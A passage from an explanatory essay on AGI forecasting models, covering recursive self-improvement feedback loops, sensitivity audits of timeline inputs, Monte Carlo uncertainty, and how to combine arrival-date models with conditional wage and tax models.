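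These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August the AI Futures Project made explicit that it forecasts what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. By November companies and governments were openly discussing a slowdown, so this assumption may not hold, and AGI could arrive later than the forecasts suggest.

The February median deserves the least weight. It comes from simulations that were very improbable under the model, and such runs tend to combine several extreme parameter values. Selecting the runs that match one observation doesn't fix a model with the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues see this risk, since they spend part of the same post looking for reasons the model failed. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

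The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace about 1.3-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

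Other observers are more willing to accept the direction of the change than its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts are based on tidy benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

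### When improvement sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed.

They measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the improvement made to it each year, and $C$ the capability of AI. Better algorithms affect further improvement by two routes, and progress accelerates by itself if

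$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable of finding further improvements. If the first term is 0.2 and the loop adds 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises annual improvement by only 0.7%, so the percentage rate of progress falls. If the loop adds 1 instead, the total is 1.2 and the rate rises.

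The condition for research taste in the AI Futures Model has the same form. Its first term is $1-\beta$ and its second is $m$, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when $m$ exceeds $\beta$.

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

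They estimate the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch AI's data on compute and ECI scores to estimate the third factor at 6.5, which means that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points.

Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient. With a return of 1, research then needs ten times the effort to keep improving algorithms at the same rate. The better algorithms also add 15 ECI points to AI's capability. Progress sustains itself if those 15 points raise research effort tenfold, or about 15% per point.

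The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

At that rate, 15 points raise research effort less than fourfold, but the loop needs a tenfold increase to sustain itself. The loop's strength is about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

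A feedback loop with a strength below 1 is consistent with METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. The numbers of researchers and chips are still growing, and such a loop can amplify their effect. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would eventually slow.

### How firm the negative result is

Two of the nine economists, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" in their note (METR, 2026) and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

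Some of its errors make the loop look too strong. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold speed-up of engineers raises total research effort less than fourfold, since research also needs computing power. Other errors make the loop look too weak. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent ECI points have probably added more than the early ones. Lifland and colleagues reached that conclusion in November, and one of their shortcuts extrapolates the rise in uplift per ECI point to get a date of July or December 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

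The return to research is just as uncertain. The paper lists a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which algorithms and other software improvements together make AI ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs still triple each year, the return is about 2.1 and the gain needed falls to about 7% a point, so the observed 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return again.

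A loop can also pass the test and later stall. Suppose training AI involves two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's compute use by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 2 units to 1.01. Efficiency nearly doubles, but further improvements to that process add almost nothing. This is the weak-link problem from the task models, applied to research. Algorithms that work only at very large scale cause a similar stall if computing power stops growing, because companies can't use them.

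Even a lasting acceleration might be too narrow to bring AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills that improve algorithms from the broader skills that increase economic output. AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Their paper gives a test for acceleration but no date for AGI, and deriving a date from that test would require a threshold for full automation.

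### What revenue could add

The calibration leaves out an economic feedback loop that appears in an extended version of the model, in which more capable AI earns more, the earnings pay for computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable. Davidson and three economists showed how to combine several such loops into one condition. Cunningham and colleagues build on that work but haven't yet estimated the condition, partly because they expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback through algorithms.

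We can make a rough estimate for a single company by combining their numbers with those of the AI Futures Project. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If the company always spends the same share of revenue on training compute, tenfold revenue buys tenfold compute, which adds about 15 points and raises revenue tenfold again. The strength of this loop is about 1, which is roughly the threshold for sustaining itself without any automated research.

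That is probably too high. Revenue also grew because customers took time to adopt AI and because companies used more of their chips to serve them, so capability explains only part of the growth. The AI Futures Project expects the leading company's revenue to grow 5- to 7-fold a year from now on, with capability rising by 15 points, which implies a strength of about 0.7 to 0.8. Nor can any company's revenue outgrow the economy for long. But even 0.7 is more than the 0.56 from automated research, and the two together exceed 1, so a model without economic feedback may leave out the larger part of an acceleration.

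### Simpler models and a delay

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill. This makes the model easier to check than the AI Futures Model, but it can't describe how superhuman taste affects progress, so its forecast ends at the automation of research. The forecast was made in February, months before METR's investigation of Anthropic.

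*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly and leaves the high ones to people. A burst of improvements from AI may therefore be weak evidence of how many will follow. AI produces a lasting acceleration only if it reaches higher branches faster than it empties the lower ones.

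The speed of the loop depends on how long an improvement in AI takes to raise the productivity of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with this delay, a gain, and a measure of how quickly progress gets harder. In August, the AI Futures Project added a related delay to its model, which had let AI benefit from better algorithms immediately. A company first has to train a new system with those algorithms, and including that training made very fast takeoffs less likely.

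### Which feedbacks each model contains

Expectations drive much of today's AI investment. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how companies decide how much to invest by extrapolating the relationship between compute and capability. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If investors come to expect automated research in 2027, they may pay for chips that bring it closer, while a loss of confidence would delay it.

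The AI Futures Model contains no such response, although its authors can revise their projections by hand. Davidson's is the only model deriving a date that directly includes all three feedbacks in the table, and it represents expectations with a single trigger.

| Model | Does higher output raise investment? | Does AI speed up research? | Do expectations raise investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No; spending follows a set path | No | No |
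| Davidson | Yes; spending depends on the size of the economy | Yes, in hardware and software | Yes, through a trigger once AI can do enough |
| *GATE* | Yes; the planner divides a larger output | Only by making more money available for research | Yes; the planner foresees the gains |
| AI Futures Model | No; revenue only helps to locate the automated coder | Yes, in software | No; the modellers project computing power |
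| Cunningham and colleagues, calibrated version | No | Yes, in algorithms | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, extended version | Yes, through computing power and data | Yes, in algorithms | No |

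## Finding out what a derived date depends on

A model that derives the date of AGI still takes many inputs as given, and some of them matter far more than others. A forecaster can find the important ones by auditing the model:

1. List every input that the model assumes, including the shapes of its curves.
2. Vary each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed.
3. Record how many years the date moves.
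4. Ask which of the influential inputs anyone can narrow with data that exist today.

For the second step, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) advises people who estimate the cost of public programmes to document where each range comes from. Its *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* adds that moving an input up and down by an arbitrary percentage is not a valid test.

The effect of a 10% increase in *GATE*'s full-automation threshold of $10^{36.5}$ operations depends on how the threshold is expressed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, adding 10% to the number of operations delays AGI by 15 days, while adding 10% to the exponent delays it by more than three and a half years. Neither change reflects what is known about the threshold.

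### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AGI needs eight more powers of ten of effective compute, and effective compute grows by one power of ten a year. Then

$$\text{years to AGI} = \frac{\text{powers of ten still needed}}{\text{powers of ten gained each year}} = \frac{8}{1} = 8$$

| Change | Years to AGI | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| Threshold is one power of ten higher | 9 | 1 year later |
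| Compute is permanently twice as high | 7.7 | 0.3 years earlier |
| Growth falls to 0.4 powers a year after year 3 | 15.5 | 7.5 years later |
| Growth falls as above, and the threshold is one power higher | 18 | 10 years later |

Doubling compute brings AGI forward only slightly because it adds just 0.3 powers of ten. The slowdown delays AGI much more because the economy has gained only three powers of ten by year 3, and the remaining five take 12.5 years at the slower rate. Offsetting the slowdown with a single jump in compute would take a thousandfold increase. Keeping the original growth rate for one more year would bring AGI forward by 1.5 years, as much as a fourfold jump in compute would.

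The last row shows that changing inputs one at a time can miss how they interact. Raising the threshold delays the derived date by one year by itself, but by two and a half years when growth is also slower. An audit should therefore also change the most influential inputs together.

An error of one power of ten is also small compared with *GATE*'s range of thresholds, which spans eight. The derived date therefore depends far more on the threshold and on sustained growth than on a one-off rise in spending.

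### Whether growth continues

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth could affect METR's time horizon. It uses OpenAI's projections, in which the company's compute grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed has to happen after compute growth slows.

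Slower growth in compute also slows down algorithms in their model, because researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate $g$, then in the long run

$$\text{growth of time horizon} = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, $\lambda$ measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $g$ halves, the time horizon grows half as fast.

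This matters for an audit, because a forecaster who slows compute growth but not algorithmic progress will underestimate the delay. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute half a power of ten a year in the worked example, and compute growth halves after year 3. AGI then arrives after 9.7 years if algorithmic progress keeps its pace, but after 13 if it also halves.

The formula holds only if $\varepsilon$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models of different sizes trained the same way. A straight line fitted the results well, though the time horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

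A bigger weakness is the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research, so AI researchers can never make up for a shortage of chips. In the AI Futures Model, they partly can. The forecast also extrapolates from the growth seen up to 2025, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since, so its dates of 2029 and 2033 are now less useful than its finding that a slowdown delays harder milestones by more.

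A model that derives investment is most useful for working out whether compute will keep growing, which is partly an economic question. Tom's Hardware reported that four large technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, to about 0.66% of *GATE*'s initial world output. If their spending kept growing at that rate and output stayed the same, it would reach 20% of output after six years and more than 60% after eight. So either AI has to raise output a great deal or spending growth has to slow. A modeller who assumes a spending path has to choose the year when growth slows, whereas a model that derives investment calculates it from the revenue from AI and how much consumption people will give up.

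Davidson's model shows how much the growth rate can matter. With the settings he chose in 2023, it put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project also reports that *GATE*'s median parameters give a date of 2034.

### The revision of April 2026

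In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder to mid-2028, from late 2029 three months earlier. The AI Futures Project published the reasons for the change. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and had evaluated new models that continued it. After reanalysing the older data as well, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% success, from those that take a person three years to those that take one year.

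The first change is mostly about data and the second is about the threshold. The AI Futures Project didn't publish how much each contributed, but Eli Lifland supplied part of the answer when a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why his forecast was later than Kokotajlo's. He started from Kokotajlo's new settings and replaced two of them with his own:

| Doubling time now | Time horizon an automated coder needs | Date of automated coder |
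|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | June 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 1 year | October 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 125 years | December 2029 |

Adding half a month to the doubling time delays the derived date by four months. If the effect is proportional, Kokotajlo's cut of one and a half months brought the date forward by about a year.

Raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 takes about seven doublings and adds 14 months, or two months per doubling. At that rate, lowering it from 3 years to 1 removes about 1.6 doublings and saves about three months. The saving could be as much as seven months, because doublings in the model speed up over time and these are the slower, earlier ones. By this rough estimate, faster measured progress accounts for about two thirds or more of the revision, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest.

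Lifland's forecast supports this. The update doesn't mention any change in his requirement, yet his median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. The comparison isn't exact, because a faster trend has more effect on a later date and because the published medians also include the forecasters' judgement about things the model leaves out.

The two causes aren't fully separate either. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and the new data included that system's measured time horizon. The same system therefore moved his forecast twice, by strengthening the evidence for a fast trend and by making the target look closer. Both changes could be right, but they aren't independent evidence.

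Even the doubling time involves judgement. Lifland thinks he chose 4.5 months because he gives slightly more weight than Kokotajlo to growth falling back towards its older, slower rate. In December, Kokotajlo had given a reason to expect such a slowdown. He argued that AI companies sped up progress from 2024 by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards for success, but they can't expand it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, also raises the possibility of a one-time boost from training AI to act as an agent.

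The same paper notes that distant forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors in the time horizon. If METR's measurements are all twice as high as they should be, correcting them makes the forecast date one doubling later, or about four months. If growth returns to a doubling every seven months, every remaining doubling takes three months longer.

### Estimating the threshold before AI reaches it

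Modellers used to estimate the threshold by comparing AI with the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks that extrapolating benchmarks now gives better evidence, because researchers can watch AI approach a milestone instead of using biology to guess how far away it is. It also thinks that brain comparisons have a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028. But those dates haven't arrived, and Hans Moravec's first forecast, made in 1988, was for 2010, which was too early.

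Trends can be informative even when people measure the level badly. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped up their coding 1.25-fold and, seven months later, 4-fold. The employees probably exaggerated, but if they exaggerated the gain by the same factor both times, it still grew twelvefold, which is more than three doublings. Coding uplift also has a clearer target than the time horizon. Kokotajlo's estimate of the uplift for an automated coder differs from the full model's by a factor of only 1.6, while his and Lifland's estimates of the time horizon differed by a factor of 125.

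That disagreement over the time horizon is partly about how to count. Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo differ over how reliable an automated coder must be, and over how to measure the length of its tasks when many people work on them in parallel. A project that occupies 125 engineers for a year lasts one calendar year but takes 125 years of work. More measurements of today's AI won't settle which number to use.

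There may be no correct finite threshold. METR's original paper describes AGI as having an infinite time horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length that people can. A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to get shorter on the way to AGI. Forecasters call this superexponential growth, and it changes how much the derived date depends on the threshold.

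Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, the next doubling of task length takes four months, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The table gives the number of months until AI reaches each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 | 27 |
| 125 years | 72 | 34 |
| 1 million years | 124 | 38 |

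On the accelerating path, AI reaches any threshold within 40 months, so the forecaster no longer needs to know the threshold accurately but has to be right about the 10%. In December, Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating trend with a constant doubling time and kept his other settings. This change to the curve's shape delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, which is more than three times as much as the whole April revision moved his date. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the automated coder arrived in 2030.

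Better measurements of AI performance on long tasks would help show whether growth is superexponential. In the comments on the April update, the AI Futures Project wrote that clear evidence of superexponential growth would move its dates much earlier. But METR has to pay people to complete the same tasks for comparison, so its costs rise as the tasks get longer. Kokotajlo feared that METR would more or less give up by 2027, just when forecasters most need to know whether growth is accelerating.

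AI could also cross the threshold without people agreeing that it had. One reader pointed out that no company will ever have to choose between laying off all its engineers and giving up AI for coding. The reply acknowledged this weakness but explained that the alternatives had all seemed worse.

All of this concerns automated coding. AGI must also do physical work and every other kind of job, so its threshold is harder to estimate. *GATE* suggests how economists might do it. In its model, once automation begins, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the share of tasks AI can do. Before that share starts to rise, a forecaster learns only that it hasn't started, but after that, two good measurements would locate the threshold. For example, if AI could do 25% of tasks, and then 40% with ten times as much compute, full automation would require another 10,000-fold increase.

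Such an estimate would be fragile. If the second figure should have been 37%, the remaining distance would be a little over five powers instead of four. Epoch AI also chose the straight line for convenience, and the model can accommodate any other shape. If the last tasks are harder to automate than the line implies, a forecaster who extends it will expect AGI too soon. Researchers might therefore narrow down the threshold partway through automation, but early data can't narrow it much.

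### From uncertain inputs to uncertain dates

An audit shows which inputs matter but not how likely each date is. To estimate that, a forecaster can run a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for every input, runs the model and records the date, repeating this thousands of times. If AGI arrives before 2030 in 30% of the runs, the estimated probability of AGI before 2030 is 30%.

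A smaller version of the worked example has nine equally likely cases. Each pairs a distance to AGI of 6, 8 or 10 powers of ten with growth of 2, 1 or 0.5 powers of ten a year.

| Distance in powers of ten | Years if growth is 2 | Years if growth is 1 | Years if growth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The median is 8 years, but the average is 9.3 because the dates spread much further on the late side than on the early side. Doubling the growth rate from 1 to 2 can bring the date forward by at most five years, while halving it to 0.5 can delay it by ten. A single date calculated from the middle values doesn't show this asymmetry.

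The derived date also depends on how the inputs are correlated. Suppose that whatever makes AI improve quickly also makes the threshold low, so that a threshold of 6 always goes with a rate of 2, 8 with 1, and 10 with 0.5. The chance that AGI arrives within three years is then one in three, up from one in nine when the inputs are independent. The AI Futures Model includes a correlation of this kind between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste.

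These probabilities cover only the possibilities the modeller put in. AGI arrives in all nine runs because every run has a finite threshold and steady growth. More runs can't reveal that the equation itself is wrong.

With Lifland's median settings, the AI Futures Project's model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. This milestone is similar to the automated coder but somewhat more demanding. The project's December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The project attributes only about two years of the five-year difference to new estimates of inputs, including slower growth in compute and staff.

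The other three came mainly from changes to the model's structure. The old version left out experiment compute as a limit on research and, by oversight, the fact that software gets harder to improve. A programming error also made AI more helpful to researchers in the model than intended. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

Forecasters therefore adjust the output by hand. The model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030, but in December Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's result and was glad he had.

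In August, Brendan Halstead thought the updated model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's judgement or trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so hold back automation. The model has no input for this possibility, so checking its inputs would not have revealed it.

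## Choosing a model for a question and combining the two kinds

Models that assume when AGI arrives suit questions that include the date, and models that derive the date suit questions about what would change it. Some questions, such as "What will wages be in 2036?", fall into neither group, and answering them takes both kinds of model.

| Question | What to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to wages or tax revenue if AGI comes in 2031? | Korinek and Suh, or another conditional model | The question supplies the date, and *GATE* doesn't calculate wages |
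| How much would a chip shortage delay AGI? | *GATE* or the AI Futures Model | The date has to respond to computing power |
| How much would an investment slump delay AGI? | A model with a spending rule | *GATE*'s planner foresees the gains from AI, so a slump never starts by itself |
| How much would a research subsidy speed AGI up? | *GATE* with its add-on for research spillovers | The add-on makes the planner undervalue research, which a subsidy would correct |
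| How likely is AGI by 2030? | An endogenous-timing model plus probabilities for its inputs | One run gives a date, not a probability |
| What will wages probably be in 2036? | Both kinds | The answer depends on an unknown date and on what follows from it |

*GATE* has no taxes or subsidies, so a user has to represent a research subsidy indirectly, by running the model with the spillover add-on and then without it. The difference between the two arrival dates is how much sooner AGI would arrive if a perfect subsidy made up for everything laboratories fail to earn from their discoveries, though a real subsidy would probably bring the date forward by less.

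Neither kind of model can by itself give the probability of AGI by 2030. The forecaster has to put probabilities on the inputs, above all the full-automation threshold, and then allow for the model being wrong. If the simulations give 40%, and the forecaster is 75% confident in the model and would otherwise say 10%, the combined probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 33%. The milestone also has to match the question, so a probability for an automated coder can't be used as the probability of AGI.

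Some decisions don't require probabilities. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. In Korinek and Suh's starting economy, it collects about 25% of output. After full automation it collects 18% if capital hasn't grown, and this falls towards 15% as capital accumulates. Revenue falls whether AGI takes 5 years or 20, so a finance ministry can see that its tax system depends on scarce labour without knowing when AGI will arrive.

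Other questions that look conditional need both kinds of model. One example is what happens to wages when companies double their investment in AI. The extra chips bring AGI forward and also leave the economy with more capital, so the forecaster first needs an endogenous-timing model to find the new date and amount of capital, and then a conditional model to find the wage.

### Weighting the scenarios

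To combine the two kinds of model, a forecaster can:

1. Divide the possible dates into groups that don't overlap, including one for no AGI within the period, and give each group a probability.
2. Run the conditional model for each group and read off the result for the same year.
3. Multiply each result by its probability and add up.

In symbols, the expected wage in year $t$ is

$$E[w_t] = \sum_i p_i\, w_t(T_i)$$

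where $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$ and $T_i$ is the date that represents it. The probabilities can come from simulations with an endogenous-timing model, from a survey or from the forecaster's own judgement.

Here is the method applied to Korinek and Suh's calibration, with capital fixed at its starting value of 4.6. The wage starts at 1.40. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Scenario | Probability | Automated share in year 10 | Wage in year 10 | Probability × wage |
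|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI after 5 years | 25% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| AGI after 20 years | 45% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Business as usual | 30% | 65% | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Weighted mean | | | | 0.80 |

The mean wage of 0.80 matches none of the three scenarios, because wages collapse or nearly collapse in two of them and hardly change in the third. A government that prepared for a wage of 0.80 would have too little support ready for workers in the AGI scenarios and far too much under business as usual. Reporting the three wages with their probabilities is more useful, with the mean kept for purposes that need a single number, such as an average over many years of budgets.

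Running the model once with an average date doesn't work, because the business-as-usual scenario has no AGI date to average. Running it once with the middle scenario gives 0.60 but leaves out the 30% chance that wages hold up.

### How far saving could change the answer

All three wages are lower bounds, because people would save and capital would grow. With fixed capital, the wage falls slightly even under business as usual, but in Korinek and Suh's simulation of that scenario it grows roughly 2% a year, which would take it to about 1.7 by year 10.

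Their upper bounds, which assume the household has as much capital as it could want, show where saving matters:

| Scenario | Lowest wage in year 10 | Highest wage in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI after 5 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AGI after 20 years | 0.60 | 4.30 |
| Business as usual | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| Weighted mean | 0.80 | 2.58 |

Almost all the uncertainty about the mean comes from the 20-year scenario. The top of its range is hard to reach because it requires about 23 units of capital, five times the starting stock. But a household that invested about 35% of output every year would roughly double its capital to 9.2 by year 10, and the wage would then be 1.63 instead of 0.60. This change alone raises the weighted mean by 0.46, while moving ten percentage points of probability from business as usual to the five-year scenario lowers the mean by only 0.08.

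With these weights, we can only be sure that the chance of a collapse by year 10 is at least 25%. It is 25% if people save enough to keep wages up in the 20-year scenario, and close to 70% if they don't.

### Choosing which dates to run

Three AGI dates are too few when the result changes quickly between them. With capital fixed, wages stop falling once 54% of the time to full automation has passed, so the wage in year 10 is 0.50 for any AGI date up to about 18 years away. It is 0.83 if AGI takes 25 years and 0.98 if it takes 30. Extra runs with AGI dates between 18 and 40 years away would improve the estimate, but those between 5 and 18 would not.

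This also makes it possible to answer a question about wages by estimating when AGI will arrive. If capital stays fixed, the probability that wages have collapsed by year 10 equals the probability that AGI arrives within about 18 years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches about 45% by 2044. With year 0 at the end of 2025, that would mean a 45% chance of collapsed wages by the end of 2035.

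The answer goes out of date when the survey does. The same paper reports that between 2020 and April 2026, the median date for a first "general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2062 to 2032. Metaculus defines AGI differently, but anyone who accepted the 2032 median would put the chance of a collapse by 2035 well above 50%.

### Dates come with circumstances

The main error in combining the two kinds of model is to carry over only the arrival date. AGI can arrive early because companies build an enormous number of computers, or because somebody finds an algorithm that gets much more out of existing computers. The economy would differ between these two cases even if AGI arrived on the same date.

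If AGI arrives in year 5, again with Korinek and Suh's calibration, the algorithm leaves capital at 4.6, while the investment boom doubles it to 9.2. That boom would require investing about 45% of output every year.

| At full automation in year 5 | Better algorithm | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Output | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Wage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labour's share of income | 18% | 10% |
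| Tax revenue compared with year 0 | 7% lower | 58% higher |

The revenue figures use the same tax rates as before, 30% on wages and 15% on capital income. A finance ministry that ran the model once for "AGI in five years" could expect a shortfall or a windfall, depending on how much capital it assumed.

The wage is the same in both columns only because full automation has already happened. In year 3, before full automation, it would be about 0.75 in the investment boom and 0.50 with the algorithm.

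When AGI arrives late, how quickly firms can use it also depends on the cause of the delay. If a chip shortage delays AGI, firms may own few computers when it arrives and take years to put it to use. If AGI is late because the threshold turned out to be very high, firms may have been building computers for decades and could use it almost at once.

The remedy is to carry the circumstances over along with the date. For every simulation of the endogenous-timing model, the forecaster records when AGI arrives and how much capital there is, then runs the conditional model with both. The expected wage becomes

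$$E[w_t] = \sum_T \sum_c P(T,c)\, w_t(T,c)$$

where $c$ stands for the circumstances and $P(T,c)$ is the probability of that date and those circumstances occurring together. In the three-scenario example, suppose half of the 20-year cases have 9.2 units of capital in year 10 and the other half have 4.6. The average wage in that group rises from 0.60 to 1.11, and the overall mean rises from 0.80 to 1.03, although the probability of each date is unchanged.

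The two models also have to describe the same economy. In *GATE*'s default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. If a forecaster put *GATE*'s AGI date into Korinek and Suh's model and let that model's household choose how much to save, the wages would come from an economy that grows far more slowly than the one that produced the date. It is better to use *GATE*'s paths for automation and capital and take only the wage formula from Korinek and Suh. That formula uses little besides the automated share and the capital per worker.

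The share of tasks automated in *GATE* has to be converted before it is used in Korinek and Suh's formula, because the two models start with different shares. Machines do 10% of tasks at the start of *GATE* and 60.8% at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations. If machines have taken over half of the tasks that remained at the start, the share is 55% in *GATE* and 80.4% in Korinek and Suh. Using 55% in Korinek and Suh's formula without converting it would describe an economy less automated than the one they start with. Capital needs a similar conversion, since *GATE* counts chips separately from factories and buildings.

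### How a scenario turns into a forecast

People who reuse a conditional result may leave out its condition. In his 2024 paper on economic policy, Korinek assumes, for clarity, that AGI will arrive in line with Hinton's prediction. This is a reasonable way to study policy, and he states the assumption openly.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, released in February 2026, goes further by assigning calendar dates to the 20-year scenario, one of five lines on its chart of world income per person. Annual growth stays at its historical trend of 2.07% until the end of 2025, then rises in a straight line to 18% in 2045. Compounding those rates puts average income in 2045 at about seven times its 2025 level, compared with one and a half times on the old trend.

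The 18% growth rate and the 20 years come from Korinek and Suh, but the starting year, the straight line and the application to the whole world were added to their results. In their model, growth approaches 18% in the long run and doesn't necessarily reach it in the year of full automation.

The chart labels its lines as scenarios, but the text cites Korinek and Suh among the "high estimates" that "predict" explosive growth. The chart omits their five-year and business-as-usual scenarios, so a reader can't see that AGI in 2045 was one choice among several. It also reuses the 2045 line up to 2030 for a scenario in which AI kills everyone in 2031, so an assumption about AGI in 2045 determines how rich people are just before an extinction unrelated to Korinek and Suh's model.

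Korinek himself spread probability more widely across his three scenarios. Korinek (2024), *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, the slides for a lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, again gives each scenario a chance above 10%, and now describes the two AGI scenarios as "within 20 years" and "within 3-5 years". Each scenario's chance must therefore be below 80%. With capital fixed, the weighted wage in year 10 could then be anything from 0.59 to 1.19.

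Taken literally, Korinek's "within 20 years" scenario includes AGI within 3 to 5 years, so a forecaster has to decide where to divide the two scenarios before giving them weights. The slides describe the longer scenario as gradual progress over two decades, which suggests that he meant the two to be separate.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

A forecaster can ask people for conditional forecasts instead of running a conditional model. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took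 about eight hours on average.

The survey describes three states that AI could reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
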